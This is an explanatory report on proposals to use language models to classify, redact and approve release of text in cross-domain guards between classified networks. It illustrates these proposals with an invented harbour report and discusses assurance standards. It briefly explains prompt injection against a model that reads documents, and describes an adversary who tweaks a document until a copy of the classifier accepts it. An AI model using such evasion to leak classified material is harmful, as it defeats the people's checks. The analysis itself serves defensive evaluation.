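# Language models as content filters and redaction tools in cross-domain guards

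## What does a cross-domain guard do, and where could a language model fit inside it?

A cross-domain guard is a device that inspects information before it passes between computer networks of different classification. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and other government bodies keep secret material on networks separate from less protected ones, but some information on those secret networks still has to reach people outside them, such as a warning for an ally or a status report for a headquarters. The guard passes, changes or holds each item according to a policy its owners set in advance. Several proposals would give part of this inspection to a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model would judge what classification a text should have, remove the sensitive parts, or decide whether the text may pass.

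Little of the detailed engineering is public. The National Security Agency's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page describes the agency office that writes the US requirements and runs Raise the Bar, a strategy for better guards. The office keeps its library of standards on Intelink, a set of government networks that outsiders cannot reach. The public sources are general catalogues of security controls, national guidance and a few conference slides. These describe a typical guard, and a real product may arrange the same steps in another order.

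### Two networks and the way down

A security domain is a network or system under one security policy, usually at one classification level. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Department of Defense briefing, gives the examples of NIPRnet, SIPRnet and JWICS, the American networks for unclassified, secret and top secret traffic. One classification level can contain more than one domain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), guidance from Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, gives the example of an "Australian Eyes Only" enclave inside a larger SECRET network. The enclave is a separate domain because some people with access to the larger network may not read what the enclave holds.

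The high side is the more protected of two connected domains, and the low side is the less protected. The terms are relative, so a SECRET network is the high side when it is connected to the internet and the low side when it is connected to a TOP SECRET network.

A cross-domain solution is any approved system that controls access or transfer between domains. Many of these systems only let a person view several domains from one desk, without moving files between them; according to Adam, this type has the most units deployed. Others, including guards, transfer data between domains. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some writers use "guard" and "cross-domain solution" interchangeably. A firewall generally joins networks at the same level and controls which connections are allowed, whereas a guard inspects the content of messages.

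When data moves from the low side to the high side, the main danger is malicious software. In the other direction it is disclosure, where someone on the high side accidentally or deliberately sends out something that should have stayed there. Guards therefore use different filters for each direction, a filter being one inspection or transformation step. An attacker may also send malicious software up to make it send data back down, so a guard that checks outgoing items cannot assume that an honest person on a clean computer prepared them.

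An organisation that never needed to release information from its high side to its low side could install a data diode, hardware that lets data flow one way only, and use it to send data upwards. It would then have no release decisions to make. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022) lists diodes among the ways to move data between domains, along with media carried by hand. If some information has to come down, something must separate what is permitted from what is forbidden. The guard's purpose is to close every downgrade path, meaning any route by which high-side information reaches the low side against policy.

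### One report on its way through

An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. An officer on a secret network has written this report about a fictional harbour:

> **SECRET**
>
> (U) The main quay at Port Callan reopened to ferries on 3 March. The port authority has closed the north channel to fishing boats until the end of April.
>
> (C) The fuel depot behind the quay can supply visiting warships for nine days. Its manager has asked the navy for a second tanker.
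>
> (S) A source in the harbour master's office, COPPER WREN, reports that the underwater sensors in the north channel have been out of order since 28 February.

The letters mark each paragraph as unclassified, confidential or secret, and the whole report takes the level of its most sensitive paragraph. These markings are the report's security label, which shows the classification and handling rules for a document or part of it. A relief agency on an unclassified network has asked for news of the port, and policy allows it to receive only the first paragraph.

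**Arrival.** The officer submits the report to the guard's high-side interface. The guard authenticates the sender and ends the network connection there. The guard itself will carry any approved content across, so no original traffic passes between the networks. It blocks by default, and an item moves on only if it satisfies the policy.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require a "trustworthy source" to review, authorise and digitally sign data before it is exported from a SECRET system. That source may be a person or a system, provided the chief information security officer has verified and authorised it, so the wording alone does not limit the role to people.

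The guard then identifies the file's format. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the relevant controls in its security and privacy catalogue, SP 800-53. A system should validate the content against the specification for that format rather than trust the file name. Filters can also cap file size and field length and restrict the permitted characters. The guard breaks the item into parts, such as body text, attachments and metadata, so that each can go to the right inspection. It must not let encrypted content through uninspected, and policy should forbid files nested more deeply than the tools can open.

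Many guards also take a file apart and rebuild a clean copy from the permitted elements, which is meant to remove hidden leftovers. For example, if the officer had pasted the secret paragraph into an unclassified note and then deleted it with change tracking on, the paragraph would be gone from the screen but still present in the file.

**Label check.** Next the guard compares the label with the destination. In NIST's example, a Secret destination may receive an item labelled Secret but not one labelled Top Secret. The Port Callan report is labelled SECRET and its destination is unclassified, so a guard that treats the document as a whole stops it here. To send the port news, the officer has to make a new document containing only the first paragraph and label it UNCLASSIFIED.

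The guard searches the text for entries on a **dirty word list** and holds any item that contains one. For Port Callan, the list would certainly include COPPER WREN. An earlier text of the NIST catalogue, preserved in Tenable's *Detection of Unsanctioned Information*, named dirty words and malicious code as things to look for before a transfer. Another Tenable entry adds that using a list of clean words alongside the dirty ones may reduce false alarms. A word list is a deterministic filter, so the same input and configuration always give the same output.

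One filter per file type may not be enough. The NIST control on redundant filtering, which CSC-ESA reproduces, requires independent filters. These must use different code and different supporting libraries, which makes them less likely to share a bug.

NIST treats human review, in which a person reads the item, as a substitute for automated filtering or a supplement to it when a fully automated decision is impossible. The reviewer has to know the subject to recognize sensitive information, such as what a sentence about sensors might reveal. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they may do worse as items grow longer or more frequent.

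**Release or hold.** An item that passes every step goes to the low side. If an item fails a filter, the guard may block it, strip out the offending part, modify it or quarantine it, depending on the policy. If a component of the guard breaks down, the guard usually stops all traffic until secure operation resumes. The guard can err by releasing an item that policy says must be held (a false release) or by holding an item that policy would allow to pass (a false hold). A false release is much worse, because an officer can appeal against a false hold, but nobody can reliably recall an item from a network they do not control.

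The guard keeps an **audit record** of every attempted transfer, whatever the outcome. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's transfer guidelines, an ideal entry records who authorised the transfer, what moved, its source and destination, and when, why and how it moved. Staff must verify the logs of SECRET and TOP SECRET systems in full at least once a month. These checks happen too late to prevent a release, but they can expose a pattern of abuse.

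### What a label can and cannot prove

If every label were correct, a guard could be simple. It would compare each item's label with the destination and either pass or block the item. Engineers could test such a guard thoroughly and gain high assurance, meaning strong evidence that it does what its specification says and nothing else.

NIST lists three questions about metadata such as labels: whether the values are correct for the data, whether anyone has changed them without authority, and whether they are firmly bound to the data they describe. A digital signature deals well with the last two. If someone alters the Port Callan report after signing, or moves its label to another file, the signature no longer matches. But a label may already be wrong when it is signed, and inspecting the label alone won't reveal this, because its correctness depends on what the text means.

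Suppose the officer, in a hurry, copies the third paragraph into the new document along with the first, labels the result UNCLASSIFIED, and signs it. The label is present and intact, and the signature correctly identifies who applied it, so every label check succeeds and the guard releases the secret. The same happens if an insider mislabels the document on purpose, or if malicious software picks the label before the officer signs. High assurance in the guard's label comparison does not prevent these leaks, because the wrong label was chosen before the guard checked it.

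So the guard also has to check the content. In the hurried officer's case, the dirty word list catches the message because COPPER WREN is still in the text. But suppose the officer instead writes a friendly line to the relief agency, "Nothing in the north channel can hear a ship pass this month." This message leaves out the source and the word "sensors" but still reveals the whole military secret, and a list of code names lets it through.

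The administrator could add "north channel" to the list. That would stop both the friendly line and the unclassified paragraph, which tells fishing boats to stay out of the north channel until the end of April. The change would replace a false release with a false hold. No choice of single words can sort these two texts correctly for the right reason, because they differ in the information they give the reader.

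The problem is worst for free prose. In a fixed-format message, such as a ship's position report, each field has a known meaning, so one field can carry the classification and rules can limit the others to permitted values. By contrast, NIST describes unstructured data as data whose structure doesn't help in writing rules about the sensitivity of its content. The security manual from GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, likewise warns that text without a strict format can be difficult to check automatically. The manual still requires agencies to run marking, format, size and keyword checks on exported data that isn't highly formatted text, and to look for unexpected attachments. These checks are useful, but they don't assess what the text means.

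Even a guard that read text better would not catch all hidden data. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that people can encode hidden data inside valid data in an effectively unlimited number of ways, so a guard handling complex files can only narrow the hidden channel. An insider might, for example, spell out a secret in the first letters of a shopping list. The case for a language model is mainly that it could catch mislabelled text that states a secret more or less openly, in words that nobody thought to put on a list.

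### A filter that reads

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers train it further so that the text it predicts after a request is a useful answer. If such a model is given a classification guide and the line about ships that nothing can hear, it may well connect the line with the state of the harbour's sensors, even though nobody put those words on a list. How often it makes such connections correctly has to be measured.

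How the model takes its input matters as much for a guard as what it can recognise. A conventional filter keeps its rules separate from the item it checks. Its word list sits in a configuration file, which nothing in the item can edit. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text. In an example from FriendliAI, a company that offers models as a service, the user message to a content-moderation model contains the instruction to act as a strict moderator, then the question about the content, and then the document, with a tag in front of each. The tags help the model tell the parts apart, but they are text too. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model treats text in the material it processes as an instruction.

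A generative model answers in text, which ordinary software then has to interpret. If asked for a paragraph's classification level, it might answer "UNCLASSIFIED" or "UNCLASSIFIED apart from the final clause", and the guard needs a rule for both. A trained classifier instead returns only scores. *DuoGuard*, a small open model for content safety, gives a separate probability for each of twelve categories of harmful content. Those categories don't cover state secrets, but an agency could in principle train a similar model on its own marked paragraphs to return the probability that a paragraph is confidential or higher.

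If the model outputs a score, the decision rule stays outside the model. For example, the guard might hold anything that scores above 0.05. If the threshold were lowered to 0.01, the guard would hold more items, including harmless ones, and let fewer secrets through. Administrators can see the threshold and test its effect on a collection of known documents.

Classifiers and generative models have more in common than their outputs suggest. The DuoGuard classifier is built on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, which are language models, and a cleverly worded document may still lower a classifier's score. But the document cannot make the classifier write a sentence, since it can only produce scores. This also makes a classifier less flexible. It cannot rewrite a report, and when the classification guide changes, an agency may have to collect new examples and retrain it, whereas a generative model may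 need only a new instruction.

### Three different jobs

Proposals for "AI in the guard" can mean quite different things, and the Port Callan report shows how far apart they are.

**Judging classification** means reading each paragraph and returning a level. Either type of model can do this, and it fits naturally next to the dirty word list. The danger of a mistake depends on what the guard does with the rating. If the model rates a paragraph marked (U) as secret, the guard can hold the item, and an error wastes someone's time. If the model rates the sensor paragraph as unclassified and the guard lowers the label, the model has created a way to downgrade classified text.

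**Redacting** means producing a new version of the text that is fit for the low side. When the paragraph markings are right, a short program can do this without a language model by deleting everything marked (C) or (S). A model becomes attractive when markings are missing or wrong, or when one sentence mixes permitted and forbidden information. It might also write a replacement, such as advice that ships should take care near Port Callan, which only a generative model can do. The model then writes part of the text that crosses, with the secret paragraph in its input, so the guard needs to inspect the output at least as carefully as the officer's draft.

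**Deciding release** means that the model's answer determines whether the guard releases the content. The model replaces the policy rules or the person who signs. A single wrong "yes" about the sensor paragraph is a false release unless another filter catches it.

The jobs can merge in practice. A developer could give one model the whole report and tell it to remove whatever is classified and send on the rest. If no independent step follows this redaction, the model has also judged the classification and decided the release. Security depends on which of the model's outputs can cause an item to reach the low side, whatever the design calls the task.

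## Who has proposed automating classification review and release, and why?

Most public proposals to automate classification review come from the US government, though NATO, Norwegian and Canadian researchers have also run studies. Most of the American proposals would help officials review old records or help authors mark new ones, and the main argument for them is that agencies now produce more classified text than people can read. Few of the American proposals concern guards.

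### The case for automation

An American official who reuses information that somebody else has classified must carry the marking over into the new document. Officials call this derivative classification, and it accounts for nearly all classification decisions. Agencies reported 15,294,087 derivative decisions and 351,150 original ones for fiscal year 2004, according to the *Report to the President 2004* from the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification for the President. Mark Bradley, a later director of the office, warned of a "tsunami" of electronic records, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies with classified data seek automation to get ahead of digital records*.

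Declassification offices have a rapidly growing workload but the same resources as before, according to June 2024 slides from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that studies declassification for the Defense Department. Officials must by law review classified documents after 25 years. At the TechNet Emergence conference in 2025, Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force director of security, said that experienced officials read every page and compare it with a security classification guide, in which an agency sets out what is secret and at what level. He said this does not scale, according to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* (2025).

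All of this concerns archives, and there is less evidence about transfer points between networks. The Air Force Research Laboratory's call for research proposals, *Transparent, Integrated, Autonomous Multi-Level Access and Transfer (TIAMAT)* (2020), sought to avoid an "unsustainable human administrator burden" in moving data from higher to lower classification levels, but gave no figures. Public official sources do not appear to show how long a reviewer at a guard spends on an item, or how many items are waiting. The burden may well be heavy, but nobody can estimate it from the size of the archives.

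Officials also point to human error. In fiscal year 2024, inspectors found errors or discrepancies in 34% of 161 classified documents from five agencies, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The most common error was a missing list of sources. Others were a wrong duration for the classification or a wrong entry for who classified the document. None of the errors the office describes is a wrong classification level. A form with compulsory fields could prevent many of them, and the office already recommends email marking tools with ready-made entries, neither of which needs a language model. The sample is small, and four of the five agencies mainly use information that others have classified.

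The guides themselves were worse. The office reviewed nine and found eight deficient. Two did not give a classification level for every element of information, and three lacked specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. Beauchamp complained of guides under which a document could be classified as either unclassified or top secret. Software could help by comparing guides and identifying contradictions. But a language model applying an ambiguous guide has no better instructions than the officer did, and it may answer confidently where a person would ask a colleague.

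Another problem is overclassification, giving information a higher level than it needs. The Information Security Oversight Office calls it longstanding and systemic, though its inspection results don't include a rate. Overclassification causes false holds at a guard. If the officer at Port Callan had marked the ferry paragraph (C), the relief agency would never have received it. Lowering the label fixes this but brings back the risk of a downgrade path.

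### Sorting old records

In November 2023 the Air Force asked small companies for software to support mandatory declassification review, which lets a member of the public or another agency request a review of a classified record. HigherGov, a site that lists government contracts, reproduces the request under the title *Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Natural Language Processing (NLP) Tool*. The Air Force's declassification office had just taken over the programme, which had a large backlog and was "almost entirely manual".

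The software would highlight passages that need a decision under the relevant guide, find similar earlier cases, and spot information that might belong to another agency. A reviewer would still go through the record line by line and tie each redaction to a legal exemption. The Air Force warned that a mistaken release could do "exceptionally grave damage to national security", the harm that defines Top Secret information.

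The Missile Defense Agency published a similar request on the same day, which HigherGov lists as *Artificial Intelligence Declassification Tool*. The agency's reviewers were working with scanned paper and keyword searches. The new tool would flag the sections most likely to contain classified information, and the reviewers would then decide whether to exclude, exempt, refer or declassify the record. The agency had reason to hurry because some of its records lose their classification automatically at the end of the calendar year unless someone reviews them first. A slow review can therefore release a secret, whereas a guard holds anything that nobody has approved.

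ARLIS has published the most detailed design. Its researchers say technology "will never supplant humans" in declassification but could help them. They are wary of giving the whole job to a single "black box" such as a large language model, because it cannot explain its answers and would have to be replaced entirely if it proved wrong. They prefer a separate model for each exemption rule, so that a reviewer can see which rule flagged a passage and an engineer can fix the model for that rule alone. Language models could still do some smaller tasks.

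Under the ARLIS design, software could withhold material without human review when an exemption depends on a single keyword or a dirty word list. Other exemptions "will always require human review", so a person would still judge passages whose sensitivity depends on context.

Newer software is supposed to be better at using context. J.D. Smith, who ran records and declassification at the Defense Department's headquarters services, gave the example of the word "kiloton", which might refer to grain in an Agriculture Department document and to a nuclear weapon in a military one. He told a public meeting in June 2024 that models could now learn such distinctions, and he called this a breakthrough. Federal News Network, which reported his remarks, gave no error rates. The State Department had already used AI on old diplomatic cables by then.

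### Helping an author mark a new document

A later solicitation, posted on the federal contracting site G2Xchange, specifically calls for language models. It refers to the Defense Department as the "Department of War", a name the department has used since September 2025. The department wants a platform that helps staff write and review classification guides, programme protection plans and operations security plans on networks up to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information. It blames the present manual process for inconsistency and overclassification. The solicitation presents "unprecedented speed and accuracy" as a goal and cites no test.

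Under this proposal, the model helps with drafting, but a person remains the author. The model would mostly help write the guides that people later use to mark documents. A mistake in a guide could therefore mislabel thousands of documents, and checking them against the guide would not reveal the error. However, a named official must approve each guide, and there is time to read it properly.

Beauchamp's proposal at TechNet Emergence also concerned classification guides. Many exist only on paper, so their writers cannot easily compare them. He wanted a database that records the conditions under which each piece of information is unclassified, secret or top secret. A program called Battering Ram, still under construction when he spoke, digitises paper guides and identifies the parts of their standard structure. If it works, it would help even people who never let a model judge a document,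 because ordinary software can look up a rule in a database.

Barzyk, Hickson and colleagues (2025) at West Point, the US Army's academy, went further and removed the message's author from the tagging process. In *A Generative Artificial Intelligence Methodology for Automated Zero-Shot Data Tagging*, they argue that tagging battlefield messages by hand is slow and prone to error, and they describe a tool they built to do it automatically. Its three tags control access and are not classification levels. The first is for messages critical to a specific user, such as those containing passwords or a unit's location. The second is for general content that outsiders may see if the system logs it, and the third is for messages unrelated to the mission.

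The researchers tagged 600 messages by hand and kept a fifth of them for validation. The better of their two models, a small one called BERT, agreed with the human tags 78% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many of the errors would have exposed a password to outsiders. Access control in the kind of network they have in mind relies on the tags, so tagging a message is close to what a guard does.

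### Deciding as traffic passes

Interest in automatic release decisions is older than today's language models. In *Innovative Cross-Domain Cyber Reactive Information Sharing (ICCyRIS)* (2017), the Air Force Research Laboratory asked for a prototype that would judge whether streaming video could cross between domains by turning speech into text, recognising people and objects, and reasoning over the results. The laboratory also wanted ways to manage data flows that "don't require a 'Man-in-the-Loop'". But users would still try out a change on known data and inspect its effects, and the laboratory did not propose that software should approve every release alone.

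The 2020 call, which came out more than two years before ChatGPT, has "Autonomous" in its title. The laboratory asked for filters for human-readable text and for redaction tools that work in near real time. In the same passage it asked for "human-in-the-loop analytic systems" and for machine intelligence that can explain itself, so the call leaves open whether a person would approve each item. The total budget of about $49.9 million also had to pay for work on mobile devices, cloud services and other matters.

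For the part of the call on machine learning in cross-domain systems, researchers were to assume an adversary who cannot influence how a classifier is trained but knows everything else about it, including its algorithm, the features it uses and the layout of its network. This adversary could make small changes to a document on their own computer until a copy of the classifier accepted it, and only then submit it to the real guard. The laboratory regarded the lack of measurable resistance to this kind of attack as a significant shortfall.

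*Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*, from GovCIO Media & Research, describes a plan for multi-level security in the Air Force's AI strategy of April 2026. Under multi-level security, one system holds information at several classification levels and shows each user only what that user may see. The Air Force wants to use automated security pipelines and cross-domain solutions to send insights from the most secret networks to fighting units in real time. Nothing in the article, including the spokesperson's remarks, assigns the release decision to a model. The strategy does call for testers to produce enough evidence for a quick decision to field a system, "not an exhaustive checklist that delays deployment", whereas guard evaluation has traditionally been closer to such a checklist.

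Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, a trade-press article that also advertises a conference panel on the subject, cites Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions, a vendor. Wilcom warns that an AI system that looks up documents to answer a question may fetch one that the analyst is not cleared to read. He recommends strictly filtering documents by attributes such as classification level before any reach the model. This method relies on correct labels and does not use the model to judge what is secret.

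### Why the settings do not transfer

Officials often speak as if one method would work for every kind of review. Smith said that the approach was "applicable to any type of information review and release you're doing", and named foreign disclosure and freedom-of-information requests as examples. The Missile Defense Agency planned to study whether its archive tool could also help with derivative classification. ARLIS has since begun testing models on real data and hopes to extend them to foreign disclosure and prepublication review, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The reading task is similar in each case, but the software would do it under very different conditions, as the Port Callan report shows.

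The three settings differ first in how much time they allow. An archive reviewer who receives the report after 25 years can spend an afternoon on it, ask the navy about the sensors and return to it the next day. The deadline applies to a year's work, so one hard document can wait. An officer writing the report has less time but can still answer a question from the marking tool, and knows better than anyone what COPPER WREN means. A guard may have only seconds if a unit is waiting for the information. It can hold a doubtful item for a person to review, but holding too many brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove.

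**The attacker** matters even more, because a guard has to withstand attacks as part of its normal use. The people who wrote paper records in 1990 were not trying to fool a language model. Marking tools mostly serve honest authors, although an insider could reword a paragraph until the tool suggests a lower level. A model could therefore do very well on thousands of old cables and still fail at a guard against the first attacker who studies it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's assumption of a fully informed adversary fits the guard, while the published requests for archive tools include no similar assumption.

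The harm from a false release also depends on when and where it happens. In 25 years the state of the harbour's sensors will probably interest only historians, but a source's name may still put a family in danger, and declassification can make it public. When a marking tool wrongly suggests UNCLASSIFIED, nothing has left the high side yet, and the officer or a content filter may catch the error, though a label check will not. A false release by the guard may reach only the relief agency's network, but the information is fresh, and an enemy who has broken into that network could use the open channel the same night.

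For these reasons, good results in an archive are weak evidence that a tool would work in a guard. A tool that misses one sensitive passage in twenty could be useful to a reviewer who reads every page. A guard with the same miss rate and no reviewer would release those passages to the low side unless another filter stopped them.

### What is in use

No known public source describes a guard on the US approved list that uses a language model to decide what to release. Product descriptions may not name every filter, though, and there may have been unpublished trials.

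The publicly visible work is in document review. In July 2025, the CIA showed the Public Interest Declassification Board several tools that speed up its declassification work, though the board's report does not identify any of them as a language model. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has put its consolidated classification guide into a searchable online portal for staff.

Official rules have so far dealt mainly with where classified information may go. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) bars agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet or to any environment not accredited for that information. The notice sets no rule on whether a model inside an accredited network may choose a classification level or approve a release.

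## Why do guard evaluators insist on deterministic filters, and could a language model meet their standard?

A guard may move information from a secret network to a less secret one, which ordinary programs on the secret network must not do. Evaluators therefore want to know what its filters will do with every possible input, including untested ones. They can work this out for a deterministic filter with short written rules. Engineers can now make a language model give the same answer to the same document every time. But nobody can write down the right answer for every document, and testing can't make up for that when an attacker chooses the documents.

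### An exception to "no write down"

In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a mathematical model of secrecy for the US Air Force. Every running program and every file has a security level. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's. Engineers shorten these rules to "no read up, no write down". A cleared user might run a malicious program by accident, and the second rule is meant to stop that program from copying secrets into an unclassified file.

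Together the rules make a downward flow impossible. Suppose a program at level L reads from a file at level A and writes to a file at level B. The first rule requires A ≤ L and the second requires L ≤ B, so A ≤ B. The information stays at its level or goes up. The same holds for a chain of programs of any length, and nobody has to inspect the programs to know this.

The rules would also stop a guard from working, so designers exempt one program, which they call a trusted subject. *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* (Heckman, Schell and Reed, 2012) describes how the GEMSOS operating system handles the exemption. Each program has two levels, a maximum for reading (R) and a minimum for writing (W). An ordinary program has R = W, and the argument above applies to it. The guard's downgrade program might have R = SECRET and W = UNCLASSIFIED. The rules then require only A ≤ R and W ≤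 B, which no longer implies A ≤ B.

GEMSOS keeps the downgrade program inside this range, so the program can't read a TOP SECRET file. But within the range, it can write anything it has read to a lower level. The operating system can't distinguish a ferry timetable from the name of a source. As Heckman and colleagues point out, even a perfect operating system can't provide assurance that a downward transfer is correct. Its correctness depends on the downgrade program and its filters.

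This program therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Evaluators prefer to keep this base small because they have to analyse all of it. GEMSOS earned the highest rating in the NSA's old evaluation scheme, Class A1, which required a formal specification, a search for hidden channels and strict control over every change. Heckman and colleagues say this analysis was feasible because the core of GEMSOS is small. A language model that decides what the downgrade program releases would also belong to the trusted computing base, adding billions of numbers that were set by training and not individually chosen by any engineer.

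### How a guard gets approved

The NSA office that writes the American requirements also oversees the testing. Its Raise the Bar strategy covers guards that protect US classified information and guards that companies sell abroad. The detailed requirements are in version 4.1, dated 11 July 2022. According to Adam, the office updates the strategy every year, but Adam still listed version 4.1 in October 2024. Public sources do not appear to name a later release, though one may exist on the government's closed networks. The public descriptions contain no explicit rule for or against language models.

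Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions*, a page from a company that sells guards, gives four principles under the acronym RAIN:

- **Redundant:** one failure does not remove the protection.
- **Always invoked:** every item goes through the security checks, even one that looks trustworthy.
- **Independent:** developers build each function separately, so that one compromised component or piece of code does not defeat the others.
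- **Non-bypassable:** no route leads around the checks, whether in the data stream, the hardware or the building.

None of these rules out a language model. Ordinary software can send every item to the model and close every other route. Independence is harder to achieve, because two models that share no code may have learned from much of the same text and may misread the same sentence.

A guard then goes to a laboratory for testing. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, the requirements draw on NIST's risk management framework, a cross-domain supplement for national security systems, and Raise the Bar. Adam describes several kinds of test. A full assessment covers all the guard's features, even those the customer doesn't plan to use. A delta assessment covers everything that has changed since the last test, and a regression assessment covers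 fixes for faults found in testing. Testers also assess rule sets separately and check the guard again where it will operate.

Adam estimates that a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars. *X-ARBITOR*, the Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement about its own guard, mentions months of laboratory assessment before the guard reached the Baseline, the NSA's list of approved products. A product must be on that list before anyone deploys it on the Defense Department's classified networks, although connections to the most secret networks may follow a different approval process. After deployment, the owners must keep patching the guard and have it re-accredited every year.

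Such a regime favours designs that keep changes small. For example, administrators can add certain filters to X-ARBITOR by writing a schema (a formal description of a data format) without changing any code, according to a fact sheet from the Air Force Research Laboratory (2021). Testers can then concentrate on the new schema.

Evaluators evidently approve guards containing components that nobody has fully verified. Heckman and colleagues counted 28 products on the approved list in January 2012 and complained that most of its transfer guards ran on ordinary operating systems with low assurance. They worked for Aesec, which had its own guard design to promote, and they wrote before Raise the Bar. But Franco, a computer scientist at the University of Cincinnati, also criticises the trusted computing bases of current cross-domain solutions. Still, engineers can recognise a bug in an operating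 system as a departure from its documented behaviour and repair it, whereas no comparable document specifies what a language model should answer about a given paragraph.

### What NIST asks of a filter

AC-4, the control on information flow in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is fully public. NIST's list of changes in the August 2025 update does not include it. The control has numbered additions called enhancements, and an organisation selects the ones it needs. Enhancements 3 to 32 mainly concern cross-domain solutions. The table lists those that matter most for filters, with an assessment of whether a language model could comply.

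| Enhancement | Requirement in plain words | Could a language model comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 8: policy filters | Check structure and content, and block, strip, modify or quarantine what fails | Yes, its answer can trigger any of these actions |
| 14: filter constraints | Accept only fully enumerated formats, which restrict both structure and content | Not when it reads free prose |
| 24: normalised format | Convert the item to a standard internal form, then write a fresh copy that fits the specification | Ordinary software can do this for the file, but prose has no specification for its meaning |
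| 26: audit | Record what each filter did, so that staff can find out why an item failed | Partly: it can supply a score, but an explanation it writes may not be the real cause |
| 27: independent filters | Use at least two filters with different code for each data type | Yes on paper, though models may share blind spots |
| 28: linear pipeline | Put the filters in a line that no item can skip | Yes |
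| 29: orchestration | Check that every filter finishes without error and in the right order | Yes, if the guard treats a late or unreadable answer as an error |
| 31: failed content | Never transfer an item that failed | Yes, if code outside the model enforces it |
| 32: transfer process | Keep the process that carries items between pipelines very simple, and let it do no filtering | Yes, if the model stays out of that process |

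Most of these requirements apply to the system around a filter, and a language model could serve as a filter within that system. AC-4 does not use the word "deterministic". Enhancement 14 comes closest because it requires fully enumerated formats, which means somebody must have written down everything a format may contain. NIST also links AC-4 to a control on how developers design secure systems, whose optional enhancements include a formal policy model and a "conceptually simple design".

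NIST does not forbid organisations from sending prose through a guard, since a human reviewer can step in where a fully automated decision is impossible. Someone who proposes letting a language model release prose is in effect claiming that a fully automated decision is now possible.

### A filter that evaluators can check completely

Suppose the navy at Port Callan has twelve tugs and wants the ferry company to know where they are. It sends messages such as `POS U T07 1420 54.2N 011.8E 06`. This one gives an unclassified position for tug 7 at 14:20, with its latitude, longitude and speed in knots. The guard's rules are short:

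| Field | Permitted values | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | POS | 1 |
| Classification | U | 1 |
| Tug | T01 to T12 | 12 |
| Time | One of the last ten minutes on the guard's clock | 10 |
| Latitude | 54.0N to 54.4N, in tenths of a degree | 5 |
| Longitude | 011.6E to 012.0E, in tenths of a degree | 5 |
| Speed | 00 to 15 | 16 |

The filter checks that the message has exactly seven fields, compares each field with its rule, and writes a new message from the approved values. It holds any message that fails a check. At any moment, 12 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 16 = 48,000 messages can pass, and a test program could try them all.

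The same count limits how much an attacker can hide in a report. Malicious software on the high side could choose a false speed or tug number to signal to an accomplice, but a choice among 48,000 messages carries less than 16 bits, about two typed characters. The guard can reduce the leak further by limiting how many reports it passes per hour.

An official decided in advance that any message of this form may be released. The filter only applies that decision, so it never has to judge whether a tug's position is secret. High assurance is achievable here because the official made the difficult judgement about meaning once, with time to think.

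Testing the filter on all 48,000 permitted messages would not show that it holds every other message. Engineers need to prove that, for every possible input, the filter releases no message outside those 48,000.

Guardol, a programming language made for guards, lets them prove statements of this type. Gacek, Hardin and colleagues explain in *Guardol* that they kept the language simple and focused on proof instead of new features. An engineer writes the filter once, along with the properties it should have. The tools translate the filter into Ada, a language common in safety-critical software, and into logical formulas. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the filter has the stated properties. *Introduction to the Guardol Language and Verification System* (2011) reports that the system can prove difficult properties without human help, including properties of programs that process tree-shaped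 data. An email with other emails attached has this shape.

Engineers used Guardol to program two guards from the defence company Rockwell Collins and one from Raytheon, according to Rockwell Collins' 2014 talk *High Performance Regular Expression Processing for Cross Domain Systems with High Assurance Requirements*. One customer wanted to specify the exact form of permitted data with regular expressions, which are compact patterns for text, according to the talk's abstract. The pattern `(0[0-9]|1[0-5])` matches the sixteen permitted tug speeds and nothing else. Rockwell Collins' developers had to make the matching correct and fast, since a slow filter makes the whole guard too slow to use.

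A proof like this shows only that the filter enforces the range it was given, so if the official typed the wrong latitude range, the filter would enforce the wrong one. The proof also depends on the hardware and on the tools that turned the program into machine code. But these assumptions are specific, and an evaluator can list them and check each one.

### No complete rule for prose

When a guard splits a complicated file into parts, it may have to keep splitting them until standard filters can inspect each one. Owl Cyber Defense calls this recursive decomposition. It works well for an image hidden inside a spreadsheet inside a report. But one of the parts left at the end is a paragraph of English, and splitting that into words doesn't help the filters inspect it.

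An evaluator might try to write a property like the one for the tugs, stating that no text the filter releases reveals the state of the harbour's sensors. The evaluator would then have to give the solver a definition of "reveal" that it could apply to a string of characters. The obstacle is that whether a text reveals the sensors' state depends on facts outside the text. The number of possible texts isn't a problem, since proofs about regular expressions can cover infinitely many strings.

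Most readers would learn nothing about sensors from the sentence "The navy has moved two more patrol boats to the north channel." But a reader who knows that the navy adds patrols whenever its sensors fail would learn that they have failed. The sentence might also have been harmless until another release made it revealing. A complete specification would have to include what every possible reader already knows.

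Classification guides don't solve this, because their rules are written for people, who fill the gaps from experience. The Information Security Oversight Office found most of the guides it reviewed deficient even for human use. A developer can instead train a model on examples of releasable and secret paragraphs. But two models can agree on ten thousand examples and disagree on the next paragraph, and the examples don't determine which model is right.

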